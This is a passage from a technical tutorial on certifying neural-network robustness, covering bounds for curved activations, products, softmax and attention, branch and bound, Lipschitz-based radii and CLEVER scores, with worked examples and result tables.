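|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.094 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.437 | 0.500 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 1.139 |

Each line meets the curve at one end of the range and stays on the correct side of it at the other. The upper line reaches 1.139 at z = 3, but a sigmoid never exceeds 1, so interval arithmetic gives a tighter upper limit there. Over the whole range the lines are much tighter, enclosing an area of about 0.53, compared with 4.17 for the rectangle that interval arithmetic uses.

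Rounding the upper line's touching point from about 0.9166 to 0.917 makes the bound invalid. A line from the left end with the sigmoid's slope at 0.917 is slightly too flat and passes below the curve by about 0.0001. A sound implementation therefore uses the end of the final search interval nearer to zero, where the slope is steeper and the line stays above the sigmoid.

### CROWN's results on curved activations

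Zhang and colleagues trained fully connected networks with tanh, sigmoid and arctan activations on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to bring accuracy close to that of ReLU networks, then computed certified radii for several choices of target class. The averages below are of ℓ∞ radii for randomly chosen targets.

| Network | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid | arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
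| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0258 | 0.0230 | 0.0325 | 0.0240 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0100 | 0.0118 | 0.0212 | 0.0136 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 neurons | 0.00114 | 0.00055 | not tested | 0.00055 |

The main comparison in the CROWN paper shows ReLU with a larger certified radius than all three curved activations on MNIST. But the ReLU values come from a three-layer network, while the others match the appendix's values for four layers. At equal depth, the sigmoid network has the largest certified radius, and with four layers the ReLU network has the smallest. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues left out the sigmoid networks because they were much less accurate. The ReLU network's radius there is about twice that of the remaining networks.

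CROWN can certify curved activations in little extra time. For the CIFAR-10 networks, an ℓ∞ certificate took about 60 seconds with tanh and 49 seconds with ReLU on a single processor core. The certified radii do not show which activation makes a network more robust, because a larger radius can come from a larger true distance or from a tighter relaxation, and the exact distances needed to tell which are not available for these networks.

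### Quadratic bounds

A parabola can follow an activation function more closely than a line. For an unstable ReLU, one valid lower bound is

z(z − l)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the quadratic lower bound is z(z + 2)/4, which meets the ReLU at z = −2, 0 and 2. The area between this bound and the ReLU is 2/3, compared with 2 for CROWN's straight lower line.

After substitution, the lower bound on the margin is a quadratic function, which is hard to minimise because it may have many local minima. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using upward-curving parabolas as lower bounds on the activation and keeping straight lines as upper bounds. In the margin's lower bound, positive weights then multiply the parabolas and negative weights multiply the lines, so the sum is convex and any local minimum is also a global minimum. They find the minimum by projected gradient descent, which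 repeatedly steps downhill and moves the point back into the permitted region whenever it leaves.

For a network with one hidden layer, the permitted region is the perturbation ball. In a deeper network, the quadratic function depends on the outputs of an earlier hidden layer, and the program only restricts each output to its own range, so it loses the relations between neurons that backward substitution is meant to preserve. In the experiments on small networks, quadratic bounds were among the tightest for two-layer networks, but Zhang and colleagues used linear bounds for the larger networks.

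### Products

Some networks also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. An LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step, multiplies its stored values by the outputs of sigmoid neurons. A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, has many more such products.

A product xy depends on two variables, so its linear bounds are planes. Suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Then x − l_x and y − l_y are both at least zero, and so is their product. Multiplying out gives a plane below xy, and the other combinations of limits give three more planes:

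xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y

xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y

xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y

xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y

If both variables range from −1 to 1, the two lower planes are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. At the corner (1, 1), where the product is 1, the second plane is exact but the first is −3. At (−1, −1), the reverse is true. The volume between each plane and the product is the same, so neither plane is better in general.

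An early transformer verifier from 2020 always used the first plane of each pair. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, take a weighted average of the two, which is also a valid bound, and adjust the weight to make the final certificate as strong as possible. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, approach the same choice through ReLUs. For two lower planes L₁ and L₂, the tighter bound at each point is

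max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

Replacing this ReLU with a lower line of slope α gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, which is again a weighted average. With this form, existing rules for choosing ReLU slopes also apply to products. One version of their method, BuFFeT, selects a plane by a fixed rule, and another optimises the choice. They compared both with the 2020 verifier on 1,400 tasks from ten text classifiers, including the small language model TinyBERT, and reported tighter bounds on most tasks but longer computing times.

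### Attention and softmax

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector. In an attention layer, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, which are all linear functions of its representation. The score between two tokens is the scaled dot product of one token's query and the other's key, so it is a sum of products. A function called softmax turns a token's scores s₁ to s_K into positive weights that add up to 1:

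a_j = e^(s_j)/(e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

The layer then uses these weights to average the value vectors, which requires another set of products. A verifier can bound softmax by relaxing the exponentials and the division one after the other, but each relaxation adds error.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Suppose the verifier has a range for every score, and the rest of the bound has given each weight a_j a fixed coefficient c_j. The task is to find the smallest possible value of c₁a₁ + … + c_K·a_K, a weighted average of the coefficients. Raising one score moves this average towards that score's coefficient, so the minimum has the scores with small coefficients at their upper limits and those with large coefficients at their lower limits. The method sorts the coefficients and tries every place to divide the list, which gives K +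 1 candidates instead of 2^K.

For example, take three scores whose exponentials each lie between 1 and 4, with coefficients 0, 1 and 3. The four candidates are:

| Exponentials | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 4/3 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4/3 |

The exact minimum is 0.67. Interval arithmetic would bound each weight separately by 1/9, its smallest possible value, and give 4/9 ≈ 0.44. But the three weights cannot all be 1/9, because they have to add up to 1.

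This minimum is the best bound possible from the coefficients and the separate score ranges alone. The final certificate can still be loose because the scores depend on the same input and may never reach their limits together. The method also replaces the values, which depend on that input too, with fixed lower limits.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi combined their softmax bound with CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers with a single attention layer. For a model that splits each MNIST image into 16 patches and distinguishes 0 from 1, the combined method certified 77.8% of correctly classified images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, compared with 20.3% for CROWN alone. With all ten digits and a radius of 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

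The gains were also smaller for a full transformer block, which adds a feed-forward network after the attention layer. The block classified 70.8% of images correctly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. It used 32-dimensional token vectors and four attention heads (parallel sets of queries, keys and values). At radius 0.02, certified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0%, and at 0.03 from 0% to 5.8%. For this model, the method computes both CROWN's bound and the new one for each rival class and keeps the larger.

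### Bounds on any computation graph

A transformer is not a simple chain of layers because, for example, its residual connections add a layer's input to its output, as in y = x + F(x). In 2020, Xu and colleagues extended linear bound propagation to such networks in a program called auto_LiRPA, which treats a network as a computation graph. Each node in the graph is one operation, and each edge carries a result to the next operation.

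Backward substitution then goes from node to node and applies each operation's rule. The rule is exact for linear operations and uses lines or planes like those above for the others. If several later operations use the same result, the program adds the coefficients from all of them before going further back. For y = x + F(x), the coefficient of x is the sum of one part from the direct x term and another from F(x).

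With this design, adding an operation requires a rule for that operation but no new algorithm for the whole network. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), auto_LiRPA supports convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, and runs on graphics processors. It is the basis of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition.

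### Splitting curved functions

Branch and bound tightens a certificate by splitting a neuron's range into parts and bounding each part separately. Splitting an unstable ReLU at zero gives two cases, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each. A sigmoid is still curved after any split, so a program has to choose where to split its range and may have to split it several times.

Shi and colleagues' method, GenBaB, splits the range at the point that leaves the smallest total area between the lines on the two sides. On the range from −2 to 3, the sigmoid's lines enclose an area of 0.53 without a split. With midpoint tangents wherever there is a choice, splitting at 0 reduces the total area to 0.36, splitting at the middle of the range reduces it to 0.30, and splitting near 1.5 reduces it to 0.19. Searching for the best point during verification would be slow, so GenBaB computes the best points in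 advance for a grid of ranges and stores them in a table. Preparing the table took between 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 13 minutes for an LSTM, and a user only has to do it once for each model.

GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the bound, since computing a new certificate for each one would take too long. To make the estimate, it updates the bound near the split neuron and then uses linear bounds saved from the first pass to go straight back to the input.

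Shi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. They had trained the networks on adversarial examples, because ordinary training leaves networks so vulnerable that verification only works at much smaller radii. They removed images that basic CROWN could certify or that an attack could change, and gave the verifier 300 seconds for each remaining image. On networks with four layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB certified the following numbers of images out of 100:

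| Activation | Without splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 82 |

On the sine network, a simpler form of branch and bound certified only 9 images. It adapts an older rule for choosing neurons and always splits in the middle. The new rule for choosing neurons raised the count to 56, and better splitting points raised it to 60. Larger networks were harder to certify. With 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB certified 24 images for sigmoid and 39 for GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use.

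The same study included small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches:

| Layers and attention heads | Images left after filtering | Without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

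Branch and bound helps a lot here, but almost all of the gain comes from splitting the ReLUs in the feed-forward parts. Also splitting the products, exponentials and divisions verifies only one or two more images per network.

Graph-based verification can also cover calculations outside the network. In one benchmark, a network outputs an operating plan for a power grid, and the verifier tries to prove that the plan satisfies the grid's physical constraints. These constraints contain sines, products and squares, which are added to the graph as nodes. An attack found a violation in one of the 23 cases, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Without splitting, the verifier proved 16.

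On some small attention models, an exact softmax bound can certify more cases than a long search. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared their method with branch and bound on a model with four tokens and 16-dimensional vectors, at a radius of 0.05. Their method certified 62.5% of cases in less than a tenth of a second each, while branch and bound certified 50.0% with a limit of ten minutes per case. All their models had at most one transformer block, so these results do not show how the bounds would behave over many blocks, where each block starts from the ranges the previous one produced.

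## How can a bound on the gradient certify robustness?

We can certify a radius from the margin at x0 and a Lipschitz bound, which limits how steeply the margin can fall nearby. If the margin is 6 at x0 and can't fall by more than 2 per unit of distance, it stays positive at any distance less than 3. Computing the margin takes one run of the network, so nearly all the work is in proving the Lipschitz bound.

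### The guarantee and its proof

The gradient ∇g(x) lists the margin's slope in each input coordinate. The margin's local Lipschitz constant L is the largest value of ‖∇g(x)‖_q over the ball of radius R around x0, where ℓq is the dual norm.

Now take any perturbation δ of size at most R. The straight line from x0 to x0 + δ stays inside the ball, and adding up the slope along this line gives the total change in the margin:

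g(x0 + δ) − g(x0) = ∫₀¹ ∇g(x0 + tδ)·δ dt ≥ −L‖δ‖_p.

The inequality holds because the dual norm limits how much a linear function can change, and at every point of the line the margin behaves like a linear function with weights ∇g. The margin at x0 + δ is therefore at least g(x0) − L‖δ‖_p, which is positive if ‖δ‖_p is below g(x0)/L. This proves the certified radius

min(g(x0)/L, R).

Overestimating L gives a smaller radius that is still valid. A sampled estimate such as CLEVER's can be too low, so the radius computed from it is not certified. Each rival class has its own L, and the untargeted radius is again the smallest of the resulting radii.

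The formula has to stop at R because L says nothing about slopes outside the ball. Consider a network with one input and the margin

g(x) = 3 − x − 9·ReLU(x − 1),

with x0 = 0. Up to x = 1 the slope is −1, and after that it is −10, so the margin reaches zero at r0 = 1.2. For R = 1 the constant is L = 1 and g(x0)/L is 3, far beyond the true distance. The cap reduces the certified radius to 1, which is correct. For R = 2 the ball includes the steep part, so L = 10 and the radius is only 0.3. A larger ball raises the cap but can also raise L, so a program has to search for a good R.

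Hein and Andriushchenko published the local form of the guarantee in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017). They also derived an explicit bound on L for networks with one hidden layer and the softplus activation, log(1 + e^z), a smooth approximation of ReLU. Earlier work had used a global constant, which limits the slope over all inputs. A global constant needs no cap on the certified radius, but steep regions far from x0 can increase it.

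### Kinks in ReLU networks

Hein and Andriushchenko assumed a continuously differentiable network. A ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the margin of a ReLU network has kinks where its gradient does not exist. In the paper that introduced CLEVER, Weng and colleagues extended the proof to ReLU networks by using one-sided directional derivatives, which measure the slope from a point in a given direction. A line segment passes through only finitely many linear pieces of the network, because there are finitely many patterns of active and inactive neurons. On each piece, the margin changes by at most L times the length of the segment inside it, so the total change is at most L times the length of the whole segment, the same bound as before.

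The kinks do not increase L either. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes the Clarke subdifferential, the usual replacement for the gradient at a kink. It contains the gradients of the neighbouring pieces and all their weighted averages. A weighted average of vectors can't have a larger norm than the largest of them, so it is enough to check the gradients of the linear pieces inside the ball.

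Software can still get this wrong, because automatic differentiation assigns one fixed slope to a ReLU at zero. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is simply x, with slope 1 everywhere. At x = 0, a program that sets the ReLU's slope to 0 returns a slope of 0, and one that sets it to 1 returns 2.

### Multiplying the layer norms

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave the oldest of these bounds in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). A weight matrix W can lengthen a vector by at most a fixed factor, its operator norm ‖W‖, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. The whole network can therefore increase distances by at most the product of its layers' norms:

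L ≤ ‖W[1]‖·‖W[2]‖·…·‖W[m]‖.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the operator norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In Example A, the rows of the first layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its norm is 2. The output row (−1, −1) also has norm 2. Multiplying the norms gives L ≤ 4, and since g(x0) = 3, the certified radius is 3/4 = 0.75, the same value that interval arithmetic gave.

This bound is global, so a program computes it once per network and then needs only one run of the network for each new input. For ℓ2 perturbations, the operator norm of W is its largest singular value, which programs usually approximate by power iteration, repeatedly multiplying a random vector by W and its transpose. This approximates the value from below, so stopping early can make L too small and the radius too large.

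Other activations contribute a factor equal to their largest slope. Luo and colleagues correct a published value of 1 for the sigmoid to 1/4. In a network with three sigmoid layers, the old value makes the radius 64 times smaller than necessary. GELU's largest slope is about 1.13, so a factor of 1 would be too small. Over twelve layers, it would make the gradient bound too small by a factor of about 4.3, and the resulting radius would no longer be proven.

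The product is loose because it treats the direction that each layer stretches most as the one that the next layer also stretches most. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) refined it with SeqLip, which measures how well these directions line up from one layer to the next. If the directions were independent and random in very wide layers, the product for a network with m layers would be too large by a factor of about π^(m−1), or roughly 960 for seven layers. Directions in trained networks are not independent, so this factor only indicates the possible size of the error.

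The certified radius is often smaller still if the program bounds the whole vector of logits instead of each margin separately. In ℓ2, a Lipschitz constant K for the logit vector gives a constant of at most √2·K for any margin, so one number covers all rival classes.

### Fast-Lip: the worst case for each gradient component

Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues introduced together with Fast-Lin, uses the fact that many neurons can't change state inside a small ball. For a network with one hidden layer, output weights w₁ to wₙ and first-layer weights W, component k of the gradient is

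w₁λ₁W₁ₖ + … + wₙλₙWₙₖ,

where λ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute pre-activation bounds over the ball of radius R, as Fast-Lin does, and sort the neurons into always active, always inactive and unstable.
2. For each input coordinate k, add up the products w_r·W_rk of the always active neurons. Call the sum C.
3. Add up the negative products of the unstable neurons to get N, and the positive ones to get P.
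4. The component lies between C + N and C + P, so its absolute value is at most the larger of |C + N| and |C + P|.
5. Take the ℓq norm of the vector of these largest values. This is an upper bound on L.

In Example A, both neurons are unstable in every ball around x0, so C is always 0. The first component of the gradient is −λ₁ − λ₂, which lies between −2 and 0. The second is −λ₁ + λ₂, which lies between −1 and 1. Their largest absolute values are therefore 2 and 1. The dual norm of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, so we add these to get L ≤ 3, which gives a certified radius of 1.0.

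Checking the four activation patterns gives the exact constant. The gradient is (−2, 0) with both neurons active, (−1, −1) or (−1, 1) with one active, and (0, 0) with none. The largest ℓ1 norm is 2, so L = 2 and the radius is 1.5, which equals r0. Fast-Lip's bound is larger because it bounds each component separately, and no activation pattern gives both the first component's largest magnitude, 2, and the second's, 1.

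For deeper networks, Fast-Lip works through the layers, keeping a range for each entry of the product of weights so far. At the next layer, it leaves the range unchanged for a neuron that is always active, sets it to zero for one that is always inactive, and widens it to include zero for an unstable one. Working from the output towards the input keeps the matrices small, because a classifier has far fewer outputs than inputs.

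The choice of norm changes which method is best, even in Example A:

| Perturbation ball | Layer norms | Fast-Lip | Exact L | Linear relaxation | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| ℓ2 | 1.5 | 1.34 | 1.5 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| ℓ1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In ℓ2, both layers have norm √2, and their product of 2 is exact. Fast-Lip combines the separate maxima 2 and 1 into √5, or about 2.24. The product of norms, though the crudest method, is tighter here because the largest singular value depends on how a matrix's columns combine, which Fast-Lip ignores.

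### Measured radii

Something similar happens in larger networks. Weng and colleagues computed the following average radii over 100 test images with random target classes. The networks have 1,024 neurons per layer, except the six-layer CIFAR network, which has 2,048.

| Network | Ball | Layer norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00263 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.129 |
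| MNIST, 2 layers | ℓ1 | 0.360 | 5.10 | 3.88 | 17.3 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00001 | 0.00264 | 0.00823 | 0.130 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | ℓ2 | 0.177 | 0.065 | 0.189 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR, 6 layers | ℓ2 | 0.0108 | 0.0033 | 0.0413 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00000 | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.0218 |

Fast-Lip's ℓ∞ radius is 81% of Fast-Lin's with two layers, 32% with four, and 6% on the seven-layer CIFAR network. The gap widens with depth because Fast-Lip multiplies ranges at every layer, so its errors build up much as they do in interval arithmetic. The radii certified using layer norms are close to zero in ℓ∞ for deep networks, but they are larger than Fast-Lip's in two of the ℓ2 rows.

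On the two-layer network in ℓ1, Fast-Lip does better than both Fast-Lin and a much slower method based on linear programming, which certified 4.47. The dual norm of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, which depends only on the largest gradient component, so Fast-Lip doesn't add maxima that belong to different activation patterns. This probably explains most of its advantage.

Fast-Lip is no faster than Fast-Lin because it must first compute the same pre-activation bounds. For ℓ∞, Fast-Lip took 0.22 seconds per image on the two-layer MNIST network, compared with 0.16 for Fast-Lin. On the six-layer CIFAR network, it took 119 seconds, compared with 37 for Fast-Lin.

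The gap also depends on training. Weng and colleagues tested a four-layer MNIST network trained on adversarial examples. Fast-Lip's ℓ∞ radius was about 35 times as large as with ordinary training (0.0505 versus 0.00145), while Fast-Lin's was about 14 times as large (0.112 versus 0.0082).

### Tighter and exact constants

RecurJac, which Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh published in 2019, improves on Fast-Lip by using the signs of the entries in the partial product. If an entry has the same sign throughout the ball, that sign determines which slope of the next activation is the worst case. RecurJac can then fix that slope and merge two layers' weights before bounding them, so that terms can cancel. It uses separate ranges only for entries whose sign can change. The method also works for other activations whose slopes have known limits.

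Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied linear bound propagation to the gradient. Backpropagation is also a computation graph, so the same node-by-node rules apply. The difficult step is multiplying an incoming gradient by a ReLU's slope, because the slope jumps from 0 to 1. RecurJac is a special case of this method with weaker relaxations. Branch and bound can tighten the bounds further. On very small networks, the bounds came close to the exact Lipschitz constants, and the method ran on networks far too large for exact computation.

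LipSDP, by Fazlyab and colleagues (2019), compares two arbitrary inputs instead of following a gradient. Let Δz be the difference between a neuron's two input values and Δh the difference between its outputs. For a ReLU, the ratio Δh/Δz lies between 0 and 1, so

(Δh)² ≤ Δh·Δz.

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative weight and adds the weighted inequalities. It then finds the smallest t for which the sum implies that the squared change in the output is at most t times the squared ℓ2 change in the input. This gives L ≤ √t. In Example A the bound is 2, the exact ℓ2 constant.

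Finding the weights means solving a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem with a constraint on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Because LipSDP handles all layers together, it can account for directions that don't line up between layers, which layer norms can't. But the matrix has a row and a column for every input and hidden neuron, so with 784 inputs and 3,000 hidden neurons it is 3,784 by 3,784. The inequality holds for any two inputs, so the constant is global and only has to be computed once per network.

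Jordan and Dimakis (2020) compute the local Lipschitz constant exactly for ReLU networks. Their method, LipMIP, handles the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. It maximises the dual norm of the gradient over the region, using a variable for each ReLU's slope. This is a mixed-integer programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solving it can take exponential time. Virmaux and Scaman had already proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, and Jordan and Dimakis showed that even approximating it is hard, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

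Computing L exactly is rarely the best use of such a solver when certifying a single input, because the same kind of programme can minimise the margin directly and find r0 itself. An exact L is more useful when one region contains many inputs of interest, or when the slope matters for some other reason.

In 2026, Luo and colleagues still find a trade-off between computation and tightness across these methods, and large architectures such as transformers remain an open problem. A residual block y = x + F(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus that of F. Even if F never increases distances, the bound is 2 per block, and multiplying the bounds for 24 blocks gives about 17 million.

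Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, because the products in its scores let the slope grow without limit as the input grows, as the slope of x² does. Local bounds exist, but one in the review for n tokens contains the factor n(n + 1), which is already 272 for an image with 16 patches.

Some researchers therefore design networks to have a small Lipschitz constant. If every weight matrix has ℓ2 norm 1 and the activations do not increase distances, the logit vector has a constant of at most 1, and the certified ℓ2 radius is the smallest margin divided by √2. The restriction can make a network less expressive, so these designs often use activations that preserve gradient norms better than ReLU does.

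### Why an exact constant can still give too small a radius

Even with an exact local constant L, the radius in the Lipschitz formula can be smaller than r0. The two are equal only if the margin falls at the maximum rate L all the way along a straight line from x0 to the nearest point where it reaches zero. Luo and colleagues write that exact local constants give exact certified radii, which is true of the radius in the formula but not always of r0.

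Example A meets this condition. As the input moves right from (0, 0), both neurons become active at once, and the margin falls by 2 per unit until it reaches zero at (1.5, 0). The margin is nowhere steeper than this in ℓ∞, so the formula gives the exact robustness radius of 1.5.

The certified radius no longer matches r0 if the original input is (−1, 0). The margin is still 3, but both neurons are now inactive and the network is flat nearby. One shortest ℓ∞ path to a margin of zero ends at (1, 2). Along it, the margin stays at 3 for the first 0.5 units and then falls by 2 per unit, so r0 = 2. The exact Lipschitz constant is 2 for any ball of radius above 0.5, and the certified radius is again 1.5 because the formula applies the steepest slope to the whole path, including the flat stretch. Linear relaxation also certifies 1.5 here and interval arithmetic certifies 1.25, while Fast-Lip still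 certifies only 1.0.

L also counts slopes in both directions, although only a fall in the margin can change the prediction. The network of Singh and colleagues shows how much this can cost. Its margin simplifies to

y₁ − y₂ = 1 + ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂),

with the same z₁ and z₂ as in Example A. At (0, 0) the margin is 1, and it never falls below 1 anywhere, so no perturbation of any size changes the prediction. But the margin rises by up to 2 per unit, so the exact constant is 2 and the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.5. DeepPoly's lower lines give a bound of 1 on this margin for a ball of any size.

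## How is a CLEVER score computed?

A CLEVER score is the margin at x0 divided by an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant L. The estimate comes from gradients at random points in the ball. Because the method needs no proof about the points it doesn't sample, it works on networks far too large for the certified methods of the time. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers had computed non-trivial certified bounds only for MNIST and CIFAR networks. Classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, take 150,528 input numbers, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR.

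Computing the gradient of the margin at a single point takes only one forward and one backward pass, even on such a network. In the original CLEVER paper, Weng and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with sampling. CLEVER stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, where "cross" refers to the difference between two classes' logits.

### Why not take the largest sample?

The simplest estimate of L is the largest gradient norm among the samples. This estimate cannot exceed L, so the radius computed from it is never smaller than the radius computed from L, and it can be much too large.

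Suppose the margin g(x0) is 3 and L is 2, so the correct radius g(x0)/L is 1.5. Suppose also that the gradient norm at a random point exceeds 2 − s with probability (s/2)¹⁰, which is roughly what happens if the norm peaks at one point of a ten-dimensional ball and falls steadily away from it. A norm above 1.9 then occurs about once in ten trillion samples. The largest of 512,000 samples is typically about 1.48, which gives a radius of 2.02 instead of 1.5.

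Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, offers a way to estimate how far the largest sample falls short.

### The extreme value theorem

If F(y) is the probability that one sample is at most y, the largest of n independent samples is at most y with probability F(y)ⁿ. As n grows, this distribution usually either collapses onto a single value or moves off towards infinity. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem therefore allows the maximum to be shifted and rescaled by amounts that depend on n. If the result approaches a limit distribution that is not concentrated on a single value, that limit belongs to one of three families:

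| Family | Probability that the maximum is at most y | Upper end | Example of samples that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−(y−a)/b)) | none | exponential or normal |
| Fréchet | exp(−((y−a)/b)^(−c)) for y > a | none | tails that shrink like a power of y |
| Reverse Weibull | exp(−((a−y)/b)^c) for y < a | a | uniform between two limits |

The location parameter is a, the scale parameter is b > 0 and the shape parameter is c > 0. The theorem resembles the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent samples tend towards a normal distribution under broad conditions.

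The gradient norm inside the ball cannot exceed L, but Gumbel and Fréchet distributions allow arbitrarily large values. Weng and colleagues therefore chose the reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end point a, and used a as the estimate of L. This choice is plausible, but a finite maximum doesn't guarantee a reverse Weibull limit, because the maxima of some bounded distributions approach a Gumbel limit.

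In the ten-dimensional example, the choice is right. The largest of 1,024 samples is at most 2 − s with probability

(1 − (s/2)¹⁰)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ exp(−s¹⁰),

which is a reverse Weibull distribution with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 10. A typical maximum of 1,024 samples is only about 1.04. But if we draw many such batches, the way their maxima spread out depends on where the end point is. A perfect fit would return a = 2 and the correct radius of 1.5, although no sample came close to 2.

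### The algorithm

N_b is the number of batches and N_s the number of samples in each.

```
function CLEVER_TARGETED(x0, c, j, R)
    g ← f_c − f_j;  S ← empty list
    repeat N_b times
        draw N_s points uniformly from the ball of radius R around x0
        compute the ℓq norm of the gradient of g at each point
        add the largest of these norms to S
    fit a reverse Weibull distribution to S
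    L_est ← end point a of the fitted distribution
    return min(g(x0)/L_est, R)

function CLEVER_UNTARGETED(x0, c, R)
    return the smallest CLEVER_TARGETED(x0, c, j, R) over all rivals j
```

The fit uses maximum likelihood, choosing the a, b and c that make the observed maxima most probable. A reverse Weibull distribution has no values above its end point a, so the fitted a is never below the largest sample. Using the fitted a instead of the largest sample can therefore only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

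The three parameters are hard to fit. Weng and Zhang report in the comments of *clever.py*, the program that does the fitting, that the optimiser sometimes reached very large values of a, b and c. This can happen because the reverse Weibull distribution approaches a Gumbel distribution as all three parameters grow in the right proportion, so maxima that look like Gumbel samples push the fitted end point towards infinity. The program adds a small penalty to prevent this. It also starts the optimiser from seven values of c between 0.1 and 100, because a bad starting value can lead to a bad fit.

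Of the seven results, the program keeps the one with the highest p-value in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions, and a low p-value means that a gap of that size would be unlikely if the fit were correct. In the CLEVER paper, the test rejected the reverse Weibull distribution at the 5% level in at most 2% of cases for ten of the eleven networks. For the other, an MNIST network using bounded ReLUs, whose outputs have a fixed upper limit, it rejected the distribution in up to 6.7% of cases.

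This support is weaker than it seems because the test compares each fit with the same maxima that produced it, which makes rejection less likely. The test is also mostly sensitive to the middle of the distribution, while the score depends on the end point, where there may be no data.

### Example A

In Example A, with an ℓ∞ ball around (0, 0), the dual norm of the gradient is 0 where both neurons are inactive and 2 everywhere else. The inactive region is a quarter of the square, so the norm at a random sample is 2 with probability 3/4. The probability that all 1,024 samples in a batch fall in the inactive region is 4^(−1024), so in practice every batch maximum is 2.

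The 500 maxima are identical, so there is no spread to fit. Weng and Zhang's program rescales the maxima by the difference between the largest and the smallest, which is zero here. When no fit reaches a p-value of 0.001, the program uses the largest sample instead. This gives L_est = 2 and a score of 3/2 = 1.5, which equals the true distance. The sampling radius R must be at least 1.5, because a smaller R would cap the score below that.

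The score is also 1.5 for ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls. The norm then takes a third value, √2 for the ℓ2 ball and 1 for the ℓ1 ball, but its maximum is still 2, which it reaches on a quarter of the ball.

Extreme value theory contributes nothing to this result. The gradient norm takes only finitely many values, so the largest one eventually dominates every batch, and the maxima have no limit distribution of the kind the theorem requires. Weng and colleagues prove that this is true of the gradient norm in any ReLU network with one hidden layer. With U neurons and d inputs, the number of different values is at most

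C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d),

where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of U. For Example A this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For a realistic network it is so large that the batch maxima differ and a continuous distribution can fit them well, but only as an approximation.

### Settings and cost

Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 samples and R = 5 in all their experiments. One score for one image and one target class therefore needs 512,000 gradients. They measured the time per batch for three ImageNet classifiers on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for home computers. Multiplying by the number of batches gives the time per score:

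| Network | Time per batch | 500 batches | 50 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 s | 24 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 s | 42 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 s | 74 minutes | 7.4 minutes |

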